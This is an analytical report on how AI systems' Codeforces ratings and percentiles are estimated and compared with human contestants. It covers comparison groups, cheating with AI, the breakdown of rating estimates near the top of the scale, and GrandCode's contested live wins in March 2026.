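| Recently active users | Has entered a contest in the past six months | AlphaCode, 72% |
| All rated users | Has ever entered a rated contest | o1-mini, 89% |
| Regular Division 1 contestants | Reaches a rating of 1900 and keeps competing | o3, by share of problems solved |
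| Olympiad finalists | Wins a place through national selection | o1-ioi, 49% |
| Programmers at large | Writes software | None |

The number of "active" Codeforces users depends on the definition. Li and colleagues put it at more than 500,000, while 123gjweq2 counted 89,352 using a stricter definition that required at least six contests.

The best evidence on who these people are comes from *FAIR* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which draws on a survey of 207 contestants and interviews with 37 contestants, coaches, problem setters and site moderators. About 92% of survey respondents were men. The survey describes committed contestants better than casual ones, since 15% of respondents were rated 2100 or above, while only 6% of the people on 123gjweq2's list are rated 1900 or above.

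Beginners often learn from a coach, but coaches told Pan and colleagues that advanced contestants improve mainly by studying alone, learning from one another and entering contests. One coach, whose teams had won medals at the ICPC World Finals, no longer felt able to teach anyone rated above 2000. Many contestants compete for enjoyment, but in some regions a high rating can also lead directly to a well-paid job, and one coach saw more and more students joining university teams for such practical reasons. The entry rules are the best evidence of contestants' ages. The IOI is for school students and the ICPC is for university students, while anyone can open a Codeforces account.

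The choice of comparison group matters most for strong systems. With its best selection step, o1-ioi had an estimated rating of 2214, which OpenAI placed above 98% of people on Codeforces. The same system beat 49% of the contestants at the 2024 IOI. The olympiad has different rules, and its contestants are far stronger than the average Codeforces user. Half of the contestants with known Codeforces ratings were above 2116, so a rating of 2214 would predict a place roughly in the middle.

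OpenAI compared o3 with people who had entered at least eight of the 12 contests it used for testing. Only eight of those contests counted for users rated below 1900, so they would have had to enter all eight to qualify. The comparison group therefore consists almost entirely of regular Division 1 contestants, and this is the most demanding comparison any of these developers made on Codeforces.

### Why one rating has several percentiles

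The table compares the developers' percentiles with those in *CodeElo*, whose team calculated them from public Codeforces ratings in November 2024.

| System | Estimated rating | Share beaten, according to the developer | Share beaten in *CodeElo*'s table |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11% | 31% |
| AlphaCode | 1238 | 72% | 62% |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62% | 63% |
| o1 | 1673 | 89% | 93% |
| o1-ioi | 1807 | 93% | 96% |
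| o1-ioi, best selection step | 2214 | 98% | over 99% |

OpenAI's figures match the *CodeElo* table in the middle of the range but not at the ends. The most likely reason is that the table includes everyone who has ever had a rating. Its description mentions no activity filter, and two odd features of the numbers also suggest this.

Accounts cluster in two rating ranges. The lowest 11 percentiles all fall between 348 and 391. After its first contest, a new account displays 500 points plus its real rating change, so a beginner who loses between 109 and 152 points lands in this range. The second cluster is between 1365 and 1418, where each percentile covers about 7 rating points, compared with about 12 on either side. Until 2020, beginners started at 1500, and a similar first loss would have left them in this second range. These accounts look like they belong to people who tried one contest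 years ago and never returned, and a six-month filter would have removed them.

This explanation is an inference, but it can be tested against OpenAI's numbers. Suppose a filter removed 24% of the accounts in the table, all rated below 808, and another 13% rated between 1258 and 1673. An account rated 808 would then outrank 11% of the remaining accounts, and one rated 1258 would outrank 62%, as OpenAI reports. The sizes of the cuts were chosen to match those two figures, but they also put 1673 at 89% and 1807 between 93% and 94%, close to OpenAI's 89% and 93%.

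The date of OpenAI's list may matter as much as any filter. If its source was about five years old, as a contestant said, the list would predate the low displayed ratings of new accounts, so far fewer people on it would be rated below 808. The newer list from 123gjweq2, which leaves out newcomers, gives similar percentiles. Its average is 1205 and its standard deviation is 378, which would put 808 at about the 15th percentile if the ratings followed a bell curve. It puts 1900 at the 94th percentile, close to OpenAI's 93rd for 1807.

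AlphaCode's 72% is high for a related reason. DeepMind counted anyone who had entered at least one contest in six months, which left out dormant accounts but kept newcomers. On 123gjweq2's list, where 55% of people are below 1200 and about 75% below 1400, a rating of 1238 would beat about 59%. Adding newcomers, all rated below 1238, would raise this to 72% if they made up about a third of the enlarged group. That seems plausible, although the two lists are more than two years apart.

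Newcomers' displayed ratings inflate weak models' percentiles. In *CodeElo*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rating of 710 put it at the 24th percentile, but it would probably have been below the 10th on a list without newcomers.

### People who enter often and people who leave early

AlphaCode's contest percentile was lower than its rating percentile. Li and colleagues suggested that higher-rated users enter more often, which would explain the difference, but they didn't test this. In the six months that *CodeElo* covers, higher-rated users had fewer rounds that could change their rating, with 54 for someone below 1400 and only 11 for someone above 2100.

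Habit is a better explanation. Advanced contestants treat contests as their main form of training, and people who enter regularly tend to get stronger. Those who do badly in their first few rounds have less reason to come back. Someone who enters once stays on a list of recently active users for six months but appears in only one set of standings.

AlphaCode's 46% therefore can't be compared with o1's 89% to measure progress, because the first is an average over contests and the second is a position on a list of ratings. AlphaCode's rating of 1238 would put it at about 60% on OpenAI's list.

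Some entrants raise a system's contest percentile. The standings include people who solve one problem and leave, and people who are only practising for a job interview. Suppose 10,000 people enter a round and 2,000 of them leave after the first problem. A system that beats 6,000 people, including all of those 2,000, has a contest percentile of 60. Among the 8,000 who kept trying, it beat 4,000, or 50%.

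There is no good estimate of how many people leave early. The effect on percentiles is probably largest for systems like AlphaCode, which solved one or two easy problems and finished among these people. It should hardly matter for o3, which usually solved six or more problems.

### Contestants who use AI

Codeforces banned most uses of AI in rated rounds in September 2024, but it can't monitor contestants at home. After a round in March 2025, soullless (2025) wrote in *Mass cheating using AI* that the number of cheaters had grown at least tenfold, and blamed OpenAI's reasoning models.

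The best-known case is Global Round 29, held on 20 September 2025, which BernatP (2025) had announced as open and rated for everyone. That evening, *AI has ruined this contest, especially for Div. 1 contestants* (SirOcylder, 2025) complained that one of the harder problems, G, was ideal for language models. It said that accounts that had struggled with other problems suddenly solved G and pushed honest contestants down the standings.

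Five days later, XG0000 (2025) noted in *When would delta rating of Global Round 29 re-update?* that the site had removed most of the suspicious solutions but hadn't recalculated the ratings. SirOcylder reported the rollback on 15 October, so for more than three weeks, later rounds may have used ratings that the site eventually corrected. Um_nik, who coordinated the round, replied to critics that no rule requires problems to resist AI and that honest contestants would have to accept some cheating.

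In the largest measurement, Pan and colleagues analysed 336 rated contests from 2022 to 2025, with 4.84 million individual entries. The site had removed 2% to 3% of entrants in Divisions 3 and 4, about 1.8% in Division 2 and 0.18% in Division 1. These figures cover every kind of cheating, and they didn't rise after the September 2024 rule.

Removals count only the people the site catches, though. Vladosiya, a Codeforces coordinator, explained in 2026 that moderators see only the submitted programs and have to act on warning signs instead of proof. Pan and colleagues therefore also looked for changes in behaviour. After the rule, the share of accepted programs written in Python rose, and many more people solved problems at almost perfectly regular intervals. Wider use of AI could explain both changes, but neither is strong evidence of it. People choose Python for many reasons, and someone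 who solves only three problems can have similar gaps between them by chance.

Contestants' own estimates are higher for the top of the standings. In *Goodbye 2025*, ink65536 (2026) reported moving up from 3141st place to 3017th when the site removed cheaters from the Good Bye 2025 round. That means the site removed 124 of the people ahead, or about 4%, and ink65536 assumed that all of them had used AI. A commenter on _ahat's blog reported that a volunteer database listed 22 of the top 200 in one 2025 round as cheaters. In 2026, a commenter on DNR's blog guessed that cheaters still made up more than a fifth of the top 100 in Division 1 after the site's removals.

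The Elo formula gives a rough idea of what this does to honest people's ratings, which none of these sources works out. Suppose Good Bye 2025 had 16,500 entrants with the same spread of ratings as 123gjweq2's list. Someone who should finish 3017th but finishes 3141st has performed like a person rated about 14 points lower. Under the site's update rule, one such result lowers their rating by 3 or 4 points. If it happened in every round, the loss would level off at around 14. If the guess about Division 1 is right, someone who should finish 80th there finishes 100th, which corresponds to a loss of 40 or 50 points.

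These amounts are small compared with the effects of submission limits or reasoning effort on a model's rating. The real distortion could be smaller, because people who cheat in every round end up with high ratings, and losing to a high-rated opponent lowers a rating only slightly. Cheaters with new accounts do more harm, since they beat people while their own ratings are still low.

A change that affects everyone is harder to detect. Yao (2026) points out in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that the rating is relative, so it doesn't move if the whole pool improves by the same amount. Yao followed 10,419 users from 2018 to 2025 and looked for signs of AI use in how they practised, such as solving more problems on the first attempt. Among users who had not reached the ICPC or IOI finals, those with stronger signs gained about 18 points less after ChatGPT's release, a difference of about 6% of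 the average gain. This correlation, based on an indirect measure of AI use, suggests that AI has changed how some people learn, but not that the rating scale has moved far.

A similar change may be under way in cybersecurity contests. In *Skill or Shortcut*, Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) found that scores on one contest platform had bunched together and solving had become faster since 2023.

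AI use by contestants can hardly have affected the published results for AlphaCode, AlphaCode 2 or o3. The last contest used to test them took place on 30 August 2024, before OpenAI had released any reasoning model. Cheaters at the time would have had to use a model like GPT-4o, which had an estimated rating of 808 and would have been useless against Division 1 contestants.

Later evaluations are more vulnerable to undetected AI use by contestants. Each undetected AI user who finishes ahead of a system makes it look weaker relative to humans than it is. The remaining contestants may also be getting stronger on average as casual users leave. Commenters on DNR's blog thought participation was already falling, with 17,000 people in one round.

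The problems have changed too. Pan and colleagues interviewed seven problem setters. Three said they would replace an easy problem that a model could solve instantly, while two thought that dealing with AI was the platform's job. Such choices may help explain why o4-mini's rating fell over time. Zheng and colleagues also saw declines in o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Percentiles from 2021 and 2026 therefore compare AI systems with different people on different kinds of problems.

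### "93% of competitors" and professional programmers

OpenAI described o1-ioi, rated 1807, as "outperforming 93% of competitors", meaning that 93% of the people on OpenAI's list had lower ratings. It doesn't mean that the model would beat 93% of the field in a contest. In a Division 1 round, nearly every official entrant would be rated higher than o1-ioi, and the model would finish ahead of someone rated 1900 only about 37% of the time.

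The 93% also isn't a share of professional programmers. Some contestants program for a living, but nobody knows how many, and most professionals never enter contests. Professionals who have never practised contest problems would probably do worse than regular contestants, so o1-ioi might well beat more than 93% of professionals in a contest.

A model's contest percentile doesn't show whether it could do the contestants' work. One coach told Pan and colleagues that contest techniques are almost never directly useful in industry. The coach said employers like to hire contestants for their passion, teamwork and ability to handle stress, which a model's rating doesn't measure.

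OpenAI's own tests show that contest performance and practical software ability are only loosely connected. From o1-preview to o1, the Codeforces rating rose by 415 points, from the 62nd percentile to the 89th. On HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 tasks modelled on real software projects, the share completed on the first attempt rose by only 3 percentage points, to 64%. From o1 to o3, the score on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software bugs, rose much more, so better contest results can come with better practical work. But OpenAI reported no human percentile for either test, and a Codeforces percentile can't substitute for one.

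## What ratings have models after o3 been given, and where does the scale stop working?

OpenAI gave o3 a rating of 2724 in February 2025. By September 2026, DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, had published a rating of 3471 for one of its models. Only a handful of people have ratings that high, and the usual ways of estimating a rating stop working near the top of the scale.

### The published ratings

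The table lists ratings that developers published for their own models. The newest come from two DeepSeek reports, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), and from Google's release of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of its Gemini model built for hard reasoning problems. A dash means the developer did not give that detail with the rating.

| Model | Date | Rating | Contests | Submissions per problem | Tools | Estimation method |
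|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 2029 | Ten in Division 2 | – | – | – |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 2719 | – | Several | Terminal | – |
| DeepSeek-R1, second test | May 2025 | 1530 | Division 1 | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 1930 | Division 1 | – | – | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 2622 | – | – | Yes | – |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | February 2026 | 3455 | 222 problems, April to October 2025 | 1 | None | – |
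| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | June 2026 | 3052 | 14 in Division 1, May to November 2025 | 10 | – | Average of contest ratings |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | June 2026 | 3206 | The same 14 | 10 | – | Average of contest ratings |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 3471 | – | – | – | – |

DeepSeek described its method for V4 in the most detail. The model wrote 32 programs for each of 114 problems. For each problem, DeepSeek drew ten of the programs at random and submitted them in random order, using tests written by its own experts. Like OpenAI, it gave the model the median human score for each problem the model solved. It converted the total score for each contest into a rank and then a rating, averaged the ratings over the possible draws of ten, and then averaged the results across the 14 contests.

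Because the draw was random, V4 had no selection step. Learned ranking added about 300 points to o3's rating, so V4-Pro's 482-point lead over o3 would probably be wider on equal terms. However, tests written outside Codeforces sometimes accept wrong programs, which would raise V4's rating. V4-Pro's rating rose from 2919 at the high reasoning setting to 3206 at the maximum, about as large a gain as o3 got from selection.

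### One model at 2029 and 1530

DeepSeek launched R1 with a rating of 2029 and released an updated version, R1-0528, four months later with a rating of 1930. The two ratings are not comparable, because DeepSeek had switched from Division 2 contests to Division 1. DeepSeek also retested the original R1, and the results table that NVIDIA reproduces on its page for the model lists the original at 1530 under the label "Codeforces-Div1", 400 points below the update.

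A model's rating can depend on the division it competes in. The Elo formula gives more credit for beating stronger people, which should offset the stronger field in Division 1, but only if a model's results change with the difficulty of the contest as a person's do. Zheng, Dong and colleagues found that they often don't. DeepSeek v3.1, a later model, scored 2242 and 1898 in two contests at Division 2 level, but 1098 and 909 in two Division 1 rounds. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, showed the opposite pattern, averaging about 2390 in Division 1 and 1500 in Division 4.

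Ratings from Division 1 rounds are especially unstable for a model that can solve only one or two of the problems. In one such round, DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem in one run and none in another, and the two ratings differed by 1,348 points. *Nemotron-Cascade*, from NVIDIA, reports a similar swing for a 14-billion-parameter model. It performed above 2600 in Codeforces Round 1015 but fell below 1000 in the Division 1 part of Round 1024, where it failed every problem eight times.

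DeepSeek's second figure for R1, 1530, also agrees better with outside tests, since LiveCodeBench Pro had rated the model at 1442 and LiveOIBench at 1617. Most of the large gap between DeepSeek's first rating and the outside ones therefore seems to have come from the choice of contests.

Ratings published under the same model name may also belong to different versions of the model. The V4.1 report lists V4-Pro at 3348, up from 3206, and V4-Flash at 3289, up from 3052. DeepSeek may have changed the contests, but that can't explain why V4-Pro's score on MathArena Apex, a set of hard mathematics problems, also rose from 38.3% to 65.3%. More likely, DeepSeek had updated both models and kept their names.

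Even careful developers rarely use the same contests. Google took its problems from April to October 2025, DeepSeek from May to November, and ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) from June to December. NVIDIA tested Nemotron-Cascade on 51 contests from January to July 2025, but tested its successor on 40 contests from the same months (*Nemotron-Cascade 2*, 2026).

The best comparison comes from a single team running several models on the same contests. DeepSeek did this for V4 and got ratings of 3206 for its own model, 3168 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 3052 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It described its model as comparable to GPT-5.4, which is reasonable given the 38-point difference.

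### Gemini 3 Deep Think and eighth place

Google released this version of Deep Think on 12 February 2026. On Codeforces that month, dhuamanilu (2026) reported its rating of 3455, noted that the model had used no tools, and asked whether anyone had tried it on recent Division 1 rounds. A person with that rating would have ranked eighth in the world. However, the rating was Google's estimate, and *GrandCode* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that the result came from past problems rather than a live contest.

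Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) used problems from every Codeforces contest from April to October 2025, but kept only those rated above 1500 by clist.by, a separate site that lists contests and rates their problems. The model had one attempt at each of the remaining 222 problems.

Deep Think might well have scored higher with ten attempts, as o3 had, instead of one. But limiting submissions doesn't limit computing power, and Google didn't say how long the model worked on each problem or how much hardware it used.

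Leaving out the easy problems would make almost no difference for a human contestant at this level. By the Elo formula, someone rated 3455 fails a 1500-rated problem about once in 77,000 attempts. Language models, including o3, are less reliable than that on easy problems, so a test without them gives a model fewer chances to fail. Easy problems also take up time in a live round.

In its description, Google doesn't give a formula for turning the results into a rating or say whether the training data ended before April 2025, though OpenAI had explained both points for o3. All the problems had been public for at least three months when Google announced the result. Outsiders therefore can't use the published description to reproduce the 3455 rating or rule out contamination, though none of this suggests that the rating is wrong.

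Google Research later tested its many-agent system, *Stellar Colosseum*, on what appears to be the same 222 problems. Its rating of 4263 was about 800 points above Deep Think's. The system had only four failures, and a result with no failures cannot be given a rating.

### Why a perfect record has no rating

Suppose a system enters a contest and finishes ahead of all n opponents, whose ratings are r₁ to rₙ. The method OpenAI used for o3 looks for the rating R that makes this result most likely. If the pairings are independent, the log-likelihood is

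L(R) = −Σ ln(1 + 10^((rⱼ − R)/400))

Raising R makes every term smaller, so L rises however high R already is. Its slope is

dL/dR = (1/173.7) × Σ P(j beats the system)

The probabilities on the right are never zero, so the slope is always positive. As the rating increases, L rises toward 0, which corresponds to a likelihood of 1, but doesn't reach it at any finite rating, so there is no best estimate. Averaging over contests, as OpenAI did, doesn't produce one either, because a sum of curves that all keep rising also keeps rising.

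A contest against 1,000 opponents rated 2000 shows how little a win says about the upper end. These are the chances that a system finishes first:

| Rating of the system | Chance of finishing first |
|---|---|
| 3000 | 4% |
| 3500 | 84% |
| 4000 | 99% |
| 4500 | 99.9% |

The win is good evidence against a rating of 3000, but it is almost no help in distinguishing 4000 from 4500, because a system with either rating would nearly always win. It sets a lower limit of about 3010, since a system rated below that would win such a contest less than 5% of the time. After ten wins in a row, the limit rises to about 3410, and each further tenfold increase in the number of wins adds another 400 points.

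The same thing happens with ratings based on problems. On a test of 34 problems, all rated 3400, a system that fails eight gets an estimated rating of about 3605. The estimate rises to about 3750 with four failures, 3880 with two and 4005 with one. If the system solves all 34, the estimate is infinite.

To publish a number anyway, someone has to add an assumption. One option is a prior, as in LiveCodeBench Pro. *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving* (2026) also estimates ratings this way. For a system that beats everyone, a prior with mean μ and standard deviation σ turns the condition for the best estimate into

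Σ P(j beats the system) = 173.7 × (R − μ) / σ²

The left side falls towards zero as R rises and the right side grows, so they meet at one finite value.

Another option is to add an imaginary result. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026), which rates agents that play games, counts one extra draw against an opponent of average strength. If all n opponents have the same rating r, a perfect record then gives

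R = r + 400 × log₁₀(2n + 1)

A third option is to cap the rating. *Solvita* finds its ratings by binary search within a fixed interval, and such a search stops at the upper end if no finite answer exists. CodeElo needs none of these options because its formula gives first place a finite rating.

The next table applies these rules to the same perfect results, against 1,000 opponents rated 2000 each time.

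| Rule | After one win | After ten wins |
|---|---|---|
| Prior with mean 1500 and standard deviation 500 | 3170 | 3540 |
| Prior with mean 1500 and standard deviation 1000 | 3390 | 3760 |
| Prior with mean 2500 and standard deviation 1000 | 3500 | 3850 |
| One imaginary draw | 3320 | 3720 |
| CodeElo's formula, averaged over contests | 3200 | 3200 |
| Search capped at 4000 | 4000 | 4000 |

The system's results are identical in every row, so the rule alone accounts for the 800-point difference. More wins don't resolve the difference, because they raise four of the estimates by several hundred points and leave the other two unchanged.

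CodeElo's rating also depends on who else enters the contest. If ten people rated 3500 joined the 1,000 opponents, first place would give a rating of 3885 instead of 3200. A model that won every contest would therefore get a higher average just because a few strong people took part.

The site's own update rule doesn't have a ceiling either. It takes the geometric mean of the expected and actual ranks, so a winner with an expected rank of s is treated as if the rank should have been √s. For a winner far above the rest of the field, this gives

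change = 200 × log₁₀(1 + √s)

before the corrections for inflation. The expected rank can't be below 1, so every win adds at least 60 points. An account that never lost would keep climbing at this rate for as long as it entered contests, and its rating would mostly reflect how many it had entered.

### Too few people near the top

Ratings become unreliable well before a system is perfect, because few people are left to compare it with. According to Li, Sun and colleagues, o3's rating of 2724 placed it 175th in the world. DeepSeek said that V4-Pro, rated 3206, would rank 23rd, and a rating of 3455 was enough for eighth place. These rankings come from different dates, but they show how quickly the list thins out, with roughly 150 people between the first two ratings and only about 15 between the last two.

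Opponents of similar strength provide most of the information about a rating. In the Elo formula, the information from one pairing is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the chance of winning. This product is 0.25 for two equal contestants, but only 0.00018 when one is rated 3500 and the other 2000. For a system rated 3500, one opponent at its own level provides as much information as about 1,400 opponents rated 2000.

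The margin of error depends heavily on how many contestants are rated near the system. If 1,000 people rated 2000 and two people rated 3500 enter a contest, the standard error for a system rated 3500 is about 210 points. Without those two, it rises to about 410. A system rated 2000 would have a standard error of 11 points with all 1,002 contestants. All three figures assume independent pairings, so the real errors are larger.

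Fourteen contests like the first would reduce the standard error to about 56 points. The 16-point difference between Deep Think and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would still be meaningless, even if the two companies had used the same contests. Some errors also don't shrink with more contests. If two or three leading contestants were overrated that year, every system compared with them would be overrated too. Problem ratings at this level have a similar weakness, because they depend on the few people who had time to attempt the hardest problems.

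### What laboratories report instead

OpenAI made Codeforces ratings popular in 2024, but some leading laboratories seem to have stopped publishing them for their main models. When Google DeepMind wanted to compare Deep Think with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in February 2026, it had to run the Codeforces test on them itself because it found no company-reported or official figures. It left out GPT-5.2 because of technical failures. In September 2026, DeepSeek's table for V4.1 had no Codeforces rating for Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Moonshot's Kimi K3. These blank cells fit the same pattern, though they don't prove that no rating exists.

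Other developers, including DeepSeek, Google and ByteDance, were still using the scale in 2026. DeepSeek, however, calls its test an internal benchmark and gave less detail about it in September than in June.

One replacement is the share of points or problems a model gets in a particular contest. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, on newer Nemotron models, gives its main results this way. With one program per problem, DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 56.8% of the points at the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics and solved 69.6% of the 2025 ICPC problems. GLM 5.2 got 66.0% and 65.7%, respectively. A percentage has a maximum, and a perfect score can be reported without a prior. But a percentage doesn't compare the model with people unless human scores are given too.

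Laboratories have also turned to tests of AI agents, which use tools to work through longer tasks. Of the 19 results in DeepSeek's main table for V4.1-Flash, only the Codeforces rating comes from competitive programming. Most of the others measure work such as repairing software or finding security flaws.

Models still have room to improve on these tests. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, which gives an agent tasks on a computer's command line, V4-Pro scored 11.8%, V4.1-Flash 30.0% and Claude Opus 5 43.3%. DeepSeek warned that standard benchmarks were increasingly saturated, and that similar scores on them did not mean its model matched the best closed models on the hardest tasks.

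## Has an AI system won live Codeforces rounds?

Codeforces has barred contestants from using AI to solve problems in rated rounds since September 2024, so there is little live evidence of how AI systems do against people there. The main exception is GrandCode, whose developers reported in April 2026 that it had finished first in three live rounds in March. Entering GrandCode broke the site's rules, and the organisers of two of the three rounds list human winners.

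### The ban on AI

MikeMirzayanov announced the rule shortly after OpenAI released o1. He wrote that neural networks had until recently struggled with even the simplest contest tasks, but were now reaching "new heights that cannot be overlooked", and he expected them to keep improving.

The rule applies to everyone taking part in a rated round while it is running, including unofficial participants. They may not give an AI system a problem, or any part or summary of one, to get code or a description of the solution, and they may not ask it to fix a program that the judge has rejected. They may use AI to translate a problem statement directly, to complete syntax and to write routine code, such as the part that reads the input. Codeforces allows any use of AI for practice outside contests. The rule was still in force in early 2026, when organisers referred to it in several contest announcements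 collected with those of MidnightCodeCup and awoo (2026).

The AI news site The Decoder expected the ban to be hard to enforce because Codeforces relies mainly on contestants' honesty. Mirzayanov conceded this in a reply to a user, and said the site also can't tell whether a contestant is working alone or getting ideas from a large team.

Because the rule covers unofficial entrants, a laboratory can't openly run its model in a rated round even if it doesn't want a rating. Before the rule was introduced in September 2024, DeepMind and OpenAI had already chosen to simulate contests for AlphaCode, AlphaCode 2 and o1, so the rule doesn't explain the lack of earlier live results. Dominater069, a contestant who assessed the new models in a post that month, thought the ban was probably right. A commenter on the post wished for an account run openly by an AI.

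### The first reports of live results

Mark Chen of OpenAI wrote that a contestant in a live round that September had used o1-mini and "achieved near master-level performance". His post is preserved in TAAFT's *OpenAI o1 Performace*, a collection of reactions to o1. Chen agreed with the decision to restrict AI in future contests. The Decoder attributed the result to o1, but Chen wrote that it was o1-mini, a smaller model.

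A Master has a rating of at least 2100, while OpenAI had estimated o1-mini's rating at only 1650. The contestant said that the prompts contained only the problem statements. Commenters on a blog post by 123gjweq2 suspected that the contestant had added hints, especially for one of the harder problems. One commenter had experimented with o1-mini and found that a small hint was often enough for it to solve a problem. Nobody published a record that would settle the question. Even without hints, a single good round would be weak evidence that OpenAI's simulated rating was too low, because a model's results vary so much between contests.

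Round 1085, a combined round on 8 March 2026, is another uncertain case. An account named after ChatGPT appeared at the top of the unofficial standings, and the user 123gjweq2 guessed that its owner used it to test AI models. A commenter suggested that the model might have looked up the published solutions, which would have been possible only if the account attempted the problems after the round, as Codeforces allows. The official winner was a person, ecnerwala.

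### How GrandCode works

A team called DeepReinforce built GrandCode. Its main model is a 397-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 that the team trained further on contest problems. Several other components support this model.

A smaller model proposes facts about a problem and checks them on small cases. In the team's example, it guesses that the answer to an array problem is the greatest distance between the first and last appearance of the same value. It compares this guess with the exact answers from a slow brute-force program and revises it if they differ. A guess that passes goes into the main model's prompt. Another model condenses very long chains of reasoning.

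GrandCode also generates test inputs to find mistakes before it submits a program. Li, Sun and colleagues checked these tests on 50 Codeforces problems. For 42 of the problems, the program that passed a basic set of tests also passed the site's hidden tests. Adding inputs on which candidate programs disagreed, and inputs designed to break a particular program, raised this to 48. All 50 passed once the system could learn from rejected submissions.

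GrandCode first estimates how hard each problem is. It answers easy problems directly, running many attempts in parallel. If this isn't enough for a problem, it continues training during the contest, adjusting a small set of extra parameters to suit that problem. This training aims to produce one excellent program, so it gives the most weight to the best attempts instead of the average. On the team's benchmark of 100 problems, it raised the share solved from 81% to 85%, and the number solved among the 20 hardest from 13 to 15.

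### Three rounds in March 2026

The team reports two scores for each round. For the separate score, the team submitted each solution independently as soon as it was ready, then added up the points. The joint score is the total a single account earned by submitting all the solutions. It is lower because the solutions reached that account later.

| Round | Date | Division | Length | Separate score | Joint score | Finishing time |
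|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1087 | 21 March | 2 | 2:00:00 | 9,269 | 8,334 | 0:51:11 |
| 1088 | 28 March | 1 and 2 combined | 2:30:00 | 16,511 | 15,008 | 1:40:35 |
| 1089 | 29 March | 2 | 2:15:00 | 11,596 | 9,506 | 0:56:43 |

According to Li, Sun and colleagues, GrandCode had the best score in all three rounds and was the first to solve every problem. The joint score is fairer to compare with people's scores, since it belongs to one entry in the standings. The separate score leaves out some penalties for repeated submissions, but the team considers these penalties small because no task took more than four attempts.

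The separate scores are more useful for judging GrandCode's speed. In Round 1088, the hardest problem started at 4,000 points and lost 12.8 points a minute. GrandCode got 2,797 points for it, a loss of 1,203, so it solved the problem after 94 minutes. The same calculation shows that it solved the other eight problems within 37 minutes, including one that it solved after three wrong submissions. In Round 1087, it solved all six problems within 21 minutes. The finishing times in the table are later, so they must refer to the joint account.

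GrandCode solved all 22 tasks in the three rounds, counting the parts of a divided problem separately. This is better than its benchmark results suggest. If it had an 85% chance of solving each task, it would solve all 22 only about 3% of the time. The contests may have been easier than the benchmark, in which a fifth of the problems come from the hardest level. GrandCode could also use the judge's feedback when a submission failed.

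### How strong was the field?

Only Round 1088 tested GrandCode against a world-class field. The other two were Division 2 rounds, which the strongest competitors can enter only unofficially. In Round 1087, the top two people on the organisers' overall list were also first and second among the rated entrants, so no stronger unofficial entrant finished ahead of them.

Round 1088 was open to everyone and offered prizes, including $1,000 in AI computing credits for the winner. Its top 15 included tourist, ksun48 and ecnerwala. If GrandCode did finish ahead of all of them without human help, it performed that day at the level of the world's best competitive programmers.

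One win is still weak evidence of how often a contestant would win again. Codeforces lists turmax, a human contestant, as the winner of Round 1088, who gained 188 points and reached a rating of 3559. Four weeks later, turmax finished 104th in Round 1094 and lost 219 points. GrandCode's wins against the two Division 2 fields add only a little evidence.

GrandCode also has no settled rating, because it used a different account in each round. Suppose a new account finishes first among 17,000 people whose ratings are spread like those of active users. Under the site's update rule, its working rating would rise by about 560 points, from 1400 to about 1960. Even with the bonus for a first contest, the site would display a rating of only about 1060, which is too low for the title of Pupil and would make the account look like a promising beginner's.

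The rounds were consecutive, which makes it harder to report only the good results. But the team chose when to stop and publish, and doesn't say whether GrandCode had entered any earlier rounds.

### Do the wins count?

Li, Sun and colleagues did not tell the other contestants about their entries, and using an AI system to solve the problems broke a Codeforces rule. They mention that Codeforces has policies against AI-generated content and may remove accounts suspected of using it. The AlphaCode team, however, had permission from Codeforces.

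The published results of the first two rounds don't show GrandCode's wins. The day after Round 1087, OtterZ (2026) named DrAsm as the winner in *Codeforces Round 1087 (Div. 2) Announcement*. GrandCode's account is missing from both the overall top ten and the list of rated entrants, though OtterZ expected the list to change again after the site recalculated the results. Proof_by_QED (2026), who co-wrote Round 1088, listed turmax first and tourist second, also without GrandCode's account. Neither post gives a reason. The GrandCode paper includes screenshots of the standings with its accounts in first place, so Codeforces most likely removed them later. The two lists don't cover Round 1089, so the status of the third win is less clear.

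Contestants who commented on Round 1088 complained about AI in general, and one wrote that AI had ruined the round. Another was impressed that administrators had banned an account within 30 seconds after it solved the last problem. About two weeks later, someone still hoped the site would take back the rating points cheaters had gained.

Months before GrandCode's rounds, DNR reported similar results from models that anyone could use. DNR looked at suspected cheaters' submissions in a Division 1 round that had just ended and concluded that AI had solved at least seven of the eight problems. DNR thought it might have solved the eighth too, but couldn't tell. DNR estimated that someone who quickly gave the problems to GPT would have finished fourth or better, and also reported that accounts using AI had beaten tourist in the two latest Division 1 rounds. This evidence is indirect, since it depends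 on identifying the cheaters correctly, and one commenter advised waiting until the site had finished its final tests and removals. But it makes GrandCode's results more believable, since AI already seemed close to solving a complete Division 1 round.

### What only a live round can settle

A live round largely avoids contamination because no model can have trained on unpublished problems, and the organisers' explanations appear only after the contest. GrandCode can search the web, with a filter meant to keep it from finding solutions, and people sometimes leak answers during a round. But if a system is the first to solve the hardest problems, there is little it could have copied.

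A live entry also has actual submission times, so evaluators don't have to invent them. OpenAI had to give o3 the median score of human solvers, whereas GrandCode's joint scores came from the same clock and scoring rules that applied to people. GrandCode also faced the same pretests and penalties for wrong submissions, and it lost points if its servers were slow. Its solutions reached the joint account late, so its scores there understate its speed.

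However, the time limit doesn't restrict computing power. GrandCode ran many attempts at once and retrained part of its model for individual problems, and the team doesn't say how much hardware this took during the rounds. Its results show that a system can beat the best people in the same amount of time, but not how much this costs or whether anyone else could afford to repeat it.

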